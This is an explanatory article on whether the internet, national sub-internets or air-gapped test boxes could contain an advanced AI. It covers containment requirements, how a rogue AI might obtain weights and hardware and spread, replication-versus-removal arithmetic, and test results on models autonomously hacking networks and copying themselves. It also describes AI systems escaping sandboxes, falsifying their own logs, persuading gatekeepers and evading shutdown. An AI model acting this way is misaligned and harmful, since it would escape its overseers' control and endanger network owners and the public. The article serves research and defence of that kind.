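# Can the internet contain an advanced AI? A single global network, national sub-internets and separate AI boxes

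## What it means to box an AI, and how the internet is put together

An AI box is a setup meant to stop an AI system from affecting anything outside a set boundary without permission. Researchers also call boxing containment or confinement. Many who recommend it see it as a supplement to alignment, the work of giving AI systems acceptable goals. Anything that crosses the boundary without permission is a leak, whether it is an action on an outside machine, a piece of data, or the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it.

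A developer may draw the boundary of an AI box around a single program, a company around a room of computers with no outside connection, and a government around a whole country's networks. The largest candidate for a box is the internet. Whether it could hold an advanced AI depends on what a box has to do, and on who would do it in a network that nobody designed as a container.

### The containment problem

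*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) sets out two aims for containing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with roughly the breadth of human ability. A container should prevent the AI from tampering with its environment without authorisation, and it should ensure that developers can trust what they observe during a test.

The second aim is easy to overlook. If an AI cannot reach the outside but can edit its own log files, its developers learn nothing reliable from testing it and may release it because of a false result. The three researchers also argued that a system that understands its situation may find ways round an off switch, so they did not accept the common reassurance that someone can always switch the hardware off. Developers have to test a new system to find out whether it is dangerous, but in the paper's words, "the tests that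 would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves".

Their example is an AI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers and whose only goal is a high score. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number the score field can hold. A capable AI might find the same bugs, then discover that the software around the game can register larger numbers, and look for flaws in that software too. Each broken boundary would bring a higher score. Breaking the last one would leave the AI running on an ordinary server, perhaps with access to the internet. The AI could do all this just to raise its score, without malice or a wish to be free.

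Babcock and colleagues drew up a list of requirements from the two aims. The container should close every channel the developers did not intend, most obviously internet access, but also radio interference, deleted files left on a disk and anything stored from one test to the next. It should keep logs out of the AI's control and include tripwires that shut the AI down if it misbehaves. Rerunning a test on the same inputs should give the same result. The hardware should return to a pristine state after each test, and experiments that run side by side should be unable to signal each other. In 2016 the researchers knew of no software that met all these requirements. They proposed stacking imperfect barriers in layers, so that an AI that exploited a flaw in one would reach only the next.

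This was preparation for AI smart enough to be concerning, which the paper said might be many decades away. For AI research at the time, it said "light" containment was enough, which would take about as much effort as using a software library. Ten years later, developers routinely build agents, AI systems that operate computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and need environments to test them in. In 2026 several agents got out of their test environments and onto the live internet. In September of that year, California's governor signed an executive order that may lead to work on a "kill switch" for AI. By then, where to set an AI's boundary and how to enforce it had become practical questions for companies and governments.

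### Sandbox, air gap and cut-off network

A sandbox is a box made by software rules, on a computer that may still be physically connected to other networks. NIST's *Sandbox*, an entry in the US standards institute's glossary, collects several official definitions. Most describe a controlled environment in which a program can use only the files, network connections and other resources that someone has authorised. A virtual machine, which is software that creates a computer within a computer, provides similar isolation at a lower level of the system. In both cases code enforces the boundary, and a mistake in the code can open it. Babcock and colleagues noted that people were still finding such mistakes in operating-system sandboxes and in leading virtual-machine products.

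*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as a separation between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only by hand, under human control. Its example is two computers on opposite sides of a room, with a person carrying a disk from one to the other. For an AI box, the separation has to cover radio as well as wire, so a working wireless card counts as a link.

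An air gap depends on having no physical connection and on the habits of the staff, which are the weaker part. Babcock and colleagues warned that developers may add a connection to get round a technical problem, and that a computer's radio emissions could carry a signal out. They added that an air gap does not help with the second aim of containment, because an isolated machine can still produce false logs or keep traces of an earlier test. The person who carries the disk is another weak point. The paper cites a role-playing experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI and persuaded the people playing his gatekeepers to let him out, although they had a financial incentive to refuse. Others later repeated the result. A game between volunteers is weak evidence of what a machine could do, but it shows that a human checkpoint can fail without any technical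 fault.

A cut-off network is much larger than an AI box, and typically covers a whole country. Engineers and policy writers call such a network a sub-internet when it can work by itself and its links to the rest of the world can be closed. The cables at the border stay in place. Operators enforce the boundary through the configuration of their equipment, under the authority of whoever can order them to change it. One operator that does not comply, or one overlooked link, leaves a way through. Everything inside the network also stays connected, so an AI in a cut-off country could still reach the rest of that country's network.

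### One request, from Lagos to Lisbon

Suppose someone in Lagos uses a laptop to open a page on a server in Lisbon. The user types a name, but the network moves data by numerical address, so the Domain Name System (DNS) translates the name into an address. *Understanding the Internet's Root Server System* (2022), an explainer from ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, describes the steps. The laptop sends its query to a resolver, a computer that does lookups for many users and often belongs to their internet provider. If the name ends in .org, the resolver queries a root server, which holds only the locations of the servers for each ending and refers the resolver to the one for .org. The .org server refers it to the site's own DNS server, which supplies the numerical address, such as 192.0.43.7. The resolver then returns the address to the laptop.

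No single organisation controls the DNS root. Twelve independent organisations run the root servers, under thirteen identities and from thousands of sites. In their joint *FAQ*, they commit to serving all users and networks without filtering, and say they may politely decline or ignore requests to block a country. Even if the root servers stopped answering, the effect would be small at first. Resolvers store earlier answers from the root for up to two days, and typically fewer than one query in a hundred needs fresh contact with a root server. A machine that already has the numerical address of its destination does not need DNS at all.

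Once it has the address, the laptop sends its request as small packets of data, each marked with the destination. The packets first enter the network of the user's provider. Engineers call such a network an autonomous system, which Hawkinson defines as having a single, clearly defined routing policy for all its addresses. APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026), the yearly routing survey by the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, counted about 77,900 autonomous systems in January 2026. About 66,500 of them are at the edge of the internet, such as the network of a university or a firm. The other 11,400 also carry traffic between other networks.

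The provider in Lagos relies on a table of routes rather than a map of the whole internet. It builds the table from what neighbouring networks announce through the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006) sets out the standard. The company that hosts the server in Lisbon announces to its neighbours that it can reach a certain block of addresses. Each neighbour compares the announcement with any routes it already has for that block and chooses the best. If its best route has changed, it announces to its own neighbours that they can reach the block through it. Announcements spread from network to network in this way until the provider in Lagos has a route too.

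When a network withdraws a route, each neighbour that was using it switches to the best alternative it has stored and announces the change. Only a neighbour with no alternative announces that it can no longer reach the block. For containment, the most important fact about BGP is that routers automatically switch to another path if one remains, so cutting a single path does not necessarily cut off a destination.

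Each network has its own view of the routing table, and none is authoritative. APNIC puts the table at about 1.05 million routes for IPv4, the older and still widespread form of internet address, but the total differs by around 50,000 depending on which network does the counting.

The packets leave Lagos at a physical point where the provider's network connects to another. Often this is an internet exchange point, a building where many networks connect to pass traffic to each other. There the provider can hand the packets to a carrier with capacity on a submarine cable, a line of glass fibres along the seabed. The carrier brings them ashore in Portugal and delivers them to the hosting company. The reply may take a different route, because network operators at the Lisbon end set their own routing policies.

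A single page view can thus involve the operator of the resolver, a root operator, the registry for .org, the provider, the exchange point, the carrier, the owners of the cable and the hosting company, in at least two countries. Each can refuse to do its own part but cannot give orders to the rest, and most never learn what the request was for. A router uses the destination address to pick the next hop, and must do so quickly to keep packets from piling up. Whether a person or a program composed the request makes no difference to that choice. Any inspection of the contents happens on separate equipment.

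The parties are far from equal, though. The average number of networks along a route fell again in 2025, which APNIC reads as a continuing trend towards centrality. One network of the US Department of Defense announces about 7% of all IPv4 addresses in the routing table, and Amazon's main network announces about 5%. Single buildings can matter too. On 7 July 2025, a fire at the Ramses Central telecommunications building in Cairo killed four people and disrupted internet and telephone services across Egypt. The stock exchange suspended trading for a time, and the disturbance showed up in routing data on the other side of the world. These choke points have many different owners and fall under many different laws.

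### Three readings of the question

The question of whether the internet can contain an advanced AI may refer to the whole internet as the outermost boundary. The AI could then go anywhere on the network, and the hope is that the network's defences would keep it from doing lasting harm, or that people could trap it there and shut it down. But a box has an outside that the AI must not affect, and banks, hospitals, power companies and several billion people are connected to the internet. Treating them as outside the box would require a barrier at every connected device and screen, while treating them as inside would leave the box protecting very little. As the request from Lagos shows, no operator could guard the whole internet.

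A more modest proposal treats national networks as compartments, like those that keep a ship afloat when one hold floods. A rogue AI, one acting outside human control in ways that nobody intended, might then stay within the country where it got loose, provided that other countries closed their links in time. Governments have legal authority over the operators on their own territory, and no comparable authority exists for the global network. But closing the links after copies of the AI have crossed protects nobody, and everything else on the network where it got loose is exposed either way.

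The question can also concern small, disconnected boxes, each a test facility that one company or state runs behind an air gap. The box keeps the AI off the internet and gives it at most an offline world, a stored copy of web pages and services in which it can browse and act. One party controls the entire boundary and can inspect all of it in person. No one can do either for a national network, let alone the internet. But every developer of a comparable system needs such a box, and a leak from the least secure one could put an AI on the open internet even if all the others held. The amount of damage would then depend on the networks outside.

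## What an AI would need to run and spread on the open internet

An AI that leaked onto the open internet would need a machine to run on, and it would stop when that machine stopped. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides what such an AI needs into four parts: a copy of the weights, hardware to run them, money or other means of getting that hardware, and a way to keep running for a long time. The ability to keep running matters most once people start trying to remove the AI.

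### Weights and hardware

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. A customer's agent can use such a model but cannot copy it. Before the model could run elsewhere, a thief, an insider or the AI itself would have to get the weights out of the company.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so an AI agent can download them as easily as a person can. The best open models trail the best closed ones by about four to eight months, according to a UK AISI estimate in techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. If that gap holds, securing a closed model's weights would delay the free release of a comparable model by less than a year.

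The file is large, so it takes time to send. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, occupies 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, over a connection that carries 1 gigabit a second, and more than four and a half days over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second.

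To run at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the memory of accelerators, the chips that data centres use for AI. A common type holds 80 gigabytes, so the 1,000 gigabytes of weights alone need 13 accelerators. The text the model is working on takes up more memory. Engineers can shrink a model by storing each parameter in half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. The trillion parameters then fit on seven accelerators and can be transferred in just over an hour.

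The trillion-parameter example is close to a real case. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Smaller models are far easier to move. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 27 gigabytes, which is less than many video games. It can be sent over a gigabit connection in under four minutes and fits on a single accelerator.

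In October 2026, two researchers at Anthropic looked at whether AI could run on cheap household electronics (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). They split a 26-billion-parameter model across fifteen Android TV boxes, which cost about 55 dollars each, and it ran at 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or a piece of one, so a hundred-word paragraph would take five or six minutes. That is too slow for conversation, but an AI could still work at that speed if nobody were waiting for its answers.

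### Renting, stealing and staying on

A copy can rent hardware or take it over. Cloud companies usually ask for a means of payment and sometimes for proof of identity. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, describes both requirements as obstacles to an AI without human help. The models that UK AISI tested had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running over long periods.

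The cost of renting hardware would also limit the number of copies, even if every provider accepted the AI as a customer. At an illustrative price of 2 dollars an hour per accelerator, the thirteen accelerators needed for one trillion-parameter copy would cost 26 dollars an hour, or nearly 4,400 dollars a week. A thousand copies would cost about 4.4 million dollars a week. They would have to keep earning or stealing that much, and every payment would leave a record with a company that could close the account.

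An AI that runs on hijacked computers has no computing bill. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a test program that spread through a network of Linux, Windows and household-type devices and ran open-weight models on machines it had taken over. Each new infection cost the attacker nothing extra. Because the program did not depend on a commercial AI service, no company could stop it by refusing its requests. Owners could still notice that their machines were slow or busy and disconnect them.

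An AI can't rely on a single machine for long. Owners reinstall software, hardware breaks, and hosting companies cut off customers who do not pay. An AI with copies in many places lasts longer because the other copies keep running when the original is shut down. If people try to remove them all, its survival depends on how quickly it can replace lost copies.

### When copies outnumber removals

Let N be the number of running copies and β the number of new copies that each one makes per week. Let γ be the removal rate, also per copy per week, counting everything from deliberate clean-up to broken hardware. The number of copies then changes according to

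dN/dt = (β − γ)N

If β is larger than γ, the population grows exponentially and doubles every ln 2/(β − γ) weeks. With β = 0.5, each copy makes a new one every two weeks on average. If γ is 0.25, the doubling time is 0.693/0.25, or about 2.8 weeks, and a thousand copies become about 12,000 in ten weeks. If defenders raise γ to 0.6 and β stays the same, a thousand copies would shrink to about 370 in ten weeks.

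So defenders can win without finding every copy, provided they remove copies faster than the rest multiply. But this can be slow. At β = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, a population of a thousand takes about 69 weeks to fall to one. In that time the surviving copies could improve their methods or find a new kind of vulnerable machine, and the population would start growing again as soon as β rose above γ.

The model is crude and is mainly useful for showing which measurements matter. It holds both rates constant, although β falls when easy targets run out and γ changes as defenders learn what to look for. It also treats all copies as equal, even though a copy that produces a paragraph every five minutes can do far less than one running on thirteen accelerators.

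### What older worms did not need

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. The Morris worm of November 1988 reached an estimated 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Conficker infected millions of Windows machines from late 2008. In 2016, Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, home routers and similar devices and used them to flood websites with traffic.

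These programs needed almost no hardware. Each was well under a megabyte, less than a millionth of the size of the trillion-parameter model, and ran on the victim's ordinary processor. People noticed the Morris worm mainly because it infected the same computers repeatedly and slowed them down. According to Tom's Hardware, a conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines within minutes.

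Zhou and Freeman estimate that an AI running on TV boxes would need 28 to 51 hours just to set itself up on a new host if it had 9 billion parameters, and that the 26-billion-parameter model would need 71 to 150 hours. Even if the larger model worked nonstop and never failed, it could complete only about 1.1 to 2.4 set-ups a week. Its real β would be lower, since each new copy would also need fifteen more boxes.

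An AI does have one advantage over the older worms, which could infect only the kinds of device their programmers had written instructions for. Zhou and Freeman found that a 9-billion-parameter model could get itself running on eight of nine hardware types, from Apple computers to several kinds of AI chip. The program that Guan and colleagues built planned a new attack for each machine. An AI worm might therefore be slow and still be able to infect far more kinds of machine.

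A clean-up of Mirai infections gives a rough value for γ, the removal rate. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that internet providers quarantined infected customers. Within 14 days, 92% of the infections were gone, against 74% among customers who received no notice. If removal ran at a constant rate, γ was about 1.26 a week with quarantine and 0.67 without. An AI that made 1.1 copies a week would grow at the lower removal rate and shrink at the higher one, so quarantine by ordinary internet providers could decide whether it spreads.

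That comparison probably overstates how well defenders would do. Restarting a device clears Mirai from its memory, but a program that saved itself to storage would be harder to remove. Quarantine also works only where a provider detects the infection and chooses to act, and many providers do not. Kimwolf, a more recent network of hijacked devices, grew to more than two million of them, mostly Android TV boxes.

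### Tests of self-replication

In 2024 the case for worrying about self-replication rested largely on argument. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023. In a threat analysis published by METR (2024), Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes then looked for something that would stop rogue AI copies from multiplying. They saw no decisive barrier to the copies growing numerous enough to do the work of thousands or millions of people. Failing to find a barrier by reasoning alone is weak evidence that none exists, and the models of 2024 were much less capable than today's.

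In early experiments, AI models copied themselves when told to. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, software tools and instructions to replicate. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reported that Meta's model produced a separate, working copy in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine of ten. The work had not been peer reviewed.

UK AISI's tests cover a wider range of skills, including obtaining computing power and passing a payment check. The institute runs them in a sandbox, with simulated banks and cloud providers where possible. When Black and colleagues first published results, they judged that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success on the institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It added that the improvement appeared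 only in controlled, simplified environments, and it found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

The tests also measure each step separately. The institute argues that a model that fails essential steps probably cannot replicate, but a model that passes them all may still be unable to combine them. For example, if replication takes ten steps and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it completes the whole sequence in only about 35% of attempts, unless it can notice its mistakes and try again.

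Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), models had to break into a computer, install a model there and check that it worked. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded 6% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6, released within a year of it, succeeded 81% of the time. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family instead of copying themselves.

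Qwen models also copied themselves, but less reliably. Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*, relaying Euronews, reports a success rate of 19% for a model with 122 billion parameters and 33% for a newer one with 27 billion. The smaller model needed only one high-end graphics processor. In one run, after a single instruction, it left working copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India within 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped the run after three stages, while the last copy was still working.

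Palisade also built a simulator that chains these results together. In it, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Starting from one copy, that implies a β of about 130 a week if no copies are removed. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, Palisade called this an upper limit. The simulator assumes an endless supply of targets. In the experiments behind it, the researchers planted weaknesses in the target computers and told the models which ones to attack. A rogue AI would have to find its own targets, and few poorly defended machines have the hardware to run a large model.

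Guan and colleagues' worm was more realistic in one respect, because it exploited common weaknesses of the kind found in real corporate networks. It also kept itself running on the hardware it captured, and Clark (2026), in his AI research newsletter *Import AI 467*, called it a "persistent, self-sufficient virus". However, it ran only on a network that the researchers had set up, so the experiment does not show how quickly real defenders would have removed it.

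Zhou and Freeman tested whether models could spread across eight simulated Android devices with no login protection. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model they tested completed the sequence by itself. GLM-5.2 was far too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model on each device. The test therefore did not show either model copying itself.

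Smaller models can already do many of the individual steps, but they make mistakes when they attempt the full sequence. Zhou and Freeman projected that models with up to 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. The projection uses an index of general ability, so it assumes a small model with the same overall score would be equally good at this task. Even a model that reached that level in a simplified test could fail against devices that require a password.

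### Would hardware hold the numbers down?

The size of the best models is one reason to expect scarce hardware to limit a rogue AI. A trillion-parameter model needs a group of connected accelerators, and most of those are in data centres whose owners pay for the electricity and have good reason to know what is running. Moving the weights may also attract attention. According to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who was not involved in Palisade's study, compared the test machines to "soft jelly". He thought that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new host would almost certainly give an attacker away.

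Even a huge network of cheap devices would provide very little computing power. Zhou and Freeman considered a network the size of Kimwolf, with two million devices. Groups of fifteen devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, but together these copies would do only as much work as roughly 40 H100s, Nvidia accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Three copies of a trillion-parameter model would need about that many H100s to hold their weights.

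Tom's Hardware calculated that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 years of agent time, even at the fastest set-up speed. The copies would work in parallel, so the elapsed time could be much shorter. Growing from one device to two million takes 21 doublings. Zhou and Freeman expect each doubling to take days, and if each took five days, the total would be about three and a half months. Removals and a shortage of suitable devices would lengthen that, and the spread might never reach two million. The number of infected devices would grow most slowly at the start, when a clean-up would be easiest but the problem hardest to see.

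Other factors weaken the hardware limit further. An infected machine can download open weights from a public site, so the machine that infected it does not have to send them. Not every machine needs to hold a model, because a few copies on good hardware could direct many simple programs of the older kind, reasoning only when something unexpected happened. A 27-gigabyte transfer to a home or a cloud server is also much less conspicuous than 100 gigabytes crossing a monitored office network.

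A rogue AI with money or a human accomplice could also get round the limit by renting computers. It could spread its copies over many providers in several countries, so that no provider would see more than a few accounts. How often the providers would catch it is unknown. UK AISI used simulated providers, and Anthropic did not test its replicators against real security controls, so their results don't settle the question.

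The strongest claims go well beyond these experiments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in September 2026 that within a year AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of machines under hostile control. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) described his company's October post as apparently the first attempt to explain how that might happen, and noted that the post did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres. Two million TV boxes could do serious damage by flooding other systems with traffic, as ordinary botnets already do, but they have the computing power of only 40 accelerators, too little to run a large population of highly capable AIs.

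On present evidence, hardware seriously limits the largest models but limits small models much less. The key figure is therefore the size of the smallest model that can reliably carry out the whole sequence. In October 2026, the only open-weight model to manage even a simplified version was larger than a terabyte. Zhou and Freeman advise making devices harder to infect and preparing for a world in which such replicators never entirely disappear.

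The limit is weakest inside AI companies. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in an environment already built to run powerful models. An AI there would find the weights, the software to run them and the accelerators in one place, and its extra copies would run on hardware already doing the same kind of work.

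## Whether the internet's defences could hold an advanced AI

Hardware limits how many copies a rogue AI can run, while the defences of other people's machines determine where it can run them and what it can reach from there. If the open internet were the only boundary, only those defences would contain the AI. The machines would include a bank's servers, a school's printer and a household's TV box, and a different owner decides how much to spend on securing each one. Even if 999 out of every 1,000 machines could resist the AI, 10,000 out of ten million would still be vulnerable.

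How much security is needed depends on what the defences are for. Defenders can stop an AI from spreading even if some machines are vulnerable, provided that they remove copies faster than new ones appear. Keeping an AI from switching off a power grid requires the grid's own control computers to resist every attempt, and good security elsewhere does little to make up for a weakness in them.

Even perfect security on every machine would not make the internet a box. Security keeps out users who lack permission, but much of the internet is open to anyone. An AI could open an email account, post on a forum or hire a freelancer without breaking into anything. Each would be a leak because the AI's developers never authorised it, even though the machine at the other end would be working as its owner intended.

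Real machines are far from perfect. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and misuse of valid accounts. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, which covers the agency's 2026 annual report, adds that energy companies and other critical operators still depend on old systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet.

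### Weak parts that everyone shares

An organisation can update its own computers and train its staff, but it cannot repair the systems that carry its traffic. *Data needs for securing Internet infrastructure* (2025), by CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, lists the weaknesses of these systems.

Routing depends heavily on trust because BGP has no built-in check that a network has the right to the addresses it announces. A dishonest or careless network can announce someone else's addresses and receive traffic meant for the real owner from any network that accepts the announcement. Some networks have done this repeatedly for months or years.

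As a partial remedy, the holder of a block of addresses can publish a record of which network may announce it, and other networks can discard announcements that contradict the record. An attacker can get round this by naming the permitted network and falsifying the path to it. Some engineers therefore think that checking the record achieves little unless networks also check the path. Others expect false paths to be longer than real ones, so routers will seldom choose them. CAIDA considers the dispute unresolved and an obstacle to progress. In 2017 the engineers who write internet standards published BGPsec, which would protect the whole path with cryptographic signatures. But it requires heavy computation by routers, and it protects a path completely only if every network along it takes part. CAIDA lists it among the remedies that operators have not deployed.

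The name system has a different weakness, which CAIDA suggests calling "abusability". Almost anyone can register a name, for good purposes or bad. Anyone who steals the password to a domain owner's account can take control of the name and every service that relies on it.

Certificates are supposed to catch some of this trickery. Organisations called certificate authorities issue them to vouch that an encryption key belongs to a particular name, and browsers rely on them when showing that a connection is secure. But certificate authorities and name servers are on the internet too, so a false routing announcement can also divert their traffic.

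Shared software spreads weaknesses in another way. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that programmers around the world had built into their products to keep logs. Its volunteer maintainers released a first fix within days. Each company that used Log4j then had to find it in its own products and issue an update, which each customer had to install. Many customers did not know they were running Log4j.

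### Why fixes spread slowly

Forged sender addresses show the problem with incentives. Every packet carries its sender's address, and attackers can replace it with a victim's address so that other servers flood the victim with replies. An internet provider can stop its customers from doing this by discarding packets with false addresses. The provider pays to set up and maintain the filter, but the filter often protects other companies' customers. If it stops working, the provider may not notice, because nothing goes wrong on its own network.

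Nobody has the authority to make all the providers act. The Internet Engineering Task Force can publish a standard, but network operators decide whether to adopt it. Attacks cross legal borders, and companies that suffer them often prefer to keep quiet, so advocates of a fix struggle to show how much damage it would prevent.

Change comes faster when one powerful party insists on it. CAIDA's example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that makes wrongly issued certificates easier to spot. It spread largely because the companies behind the main browsers began to require it. In *The Politics of Internet Security*, Sherman (2020) argued that large American firms control enough of the routing and naming systems to improve security at large scale, and that many were not fully using this power. He proposed that the US government write security practices into its purchasing rules,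 which would give suppliers a commercial reason to fix problems that mainly hurt others.

An AI that got loose could therefore rely on weaknesses in the internet's foundations that engineers have understood for years and have already designed remedies for.

### How well AI models attack simulated networks

UK AISI measures AI models' hacking skill by having them attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The model has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from one computer to another and finally steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. UK AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

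Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the rise from three to six. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery.

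Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network. The model starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders or defensive tools, and isn't penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against strong defences. In July, AISI noted that its ranges still lacked these protections.

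Defenders could make a large difference, because a long attack gives them many chances to notice it. If each of the 32 steps carried an independent 5% risk of detection, only about 19% of attacks would finish undetected. Even so, an AI that attacked five such networks, and would succeed unless detected, would get through about one of them on average.

Repeated attempts can be cheap. A long run on one of the institute's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which put open models about seven months behind the leading closed ones.

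UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, gives results from a much harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. The range has automated protection software and separate account systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the network. Its designers planted no route for an attacker to find. They spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

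Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short one more run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

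Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. UK AISI had switched off their safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. The testers had also turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though they still had no login credentials. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

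Sceptics point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its release did not lead to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* considers this argument. But GPT-5.5 has safeguards, and OpenAI can monitor how customers use it and close their accounts. A rogue AI running on open weights would not face these restrictions.

The NCSC has also reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, AI gave the attackers no new powers, but it made their attacks on old weaknesses faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is a serious change for a boundary made of neglected machines, many of which have been safe only because no human attacker thought them worth the time.

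An unnamed US official confirmed that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities within hours during a joint test with intelligence agencies, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. Mark Warner, vice-chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, went further at a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026. Citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), he said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The public evidence supports only the official's weaker claim, and the NSA declined to comment. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in *The Economist*, later wrote that it would be a mistake to take the remark literally, as Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually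 happened* reports. The agencies had also let the model in, whereas an AI loose on the internet would first have to reach networks that the government keeps separate from the internet.

### The same models on defence

Software owners can use AI models to find flaws before attackers do. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies and agencies so that they could secure important software. The results include more than 10,000 serious flaws by Anthropic's own count, about 2,000 bugs at the internet company Cloudflare and 271 fixes in the Firefox browser, according to International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Defenders can also use AI to detect and investigate intrusions and to automate part of the response.

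Using AI models for defence still takes human effort. UK AISI used models to look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems, found some and fixed them. The methods that took more human work gave clearer results that staff could act on.

Defenders have real advantages. They can examine the source code of their own software, sometimes with a better model than attackers have, and a single repair can protect every customer who installs it. But fixing a flaw after finding it takes time, because someone has to write and test the repair, and then thousands or millions of owners have to install it. Attackers can study a published repair to work out what was wrong, so publishing it may increase the danger to owners who haven't installed it yet. The NCSC now wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, but few owners of household devices will do so.

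Defenders also need permission to use the models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models, and the company complied by disabling those models for all customers. More than 100 security specialists objected that the order took good tools away from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly.

RUSI, a British defence think tank, expects that if attackers and defenders have equally good tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as rare skills, insiders and attacks that involve physical equipment. Better software would therefore give an AI more reason to work through people, by deceiving or paying someone who already has access.

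### Hardening against a superintelligence

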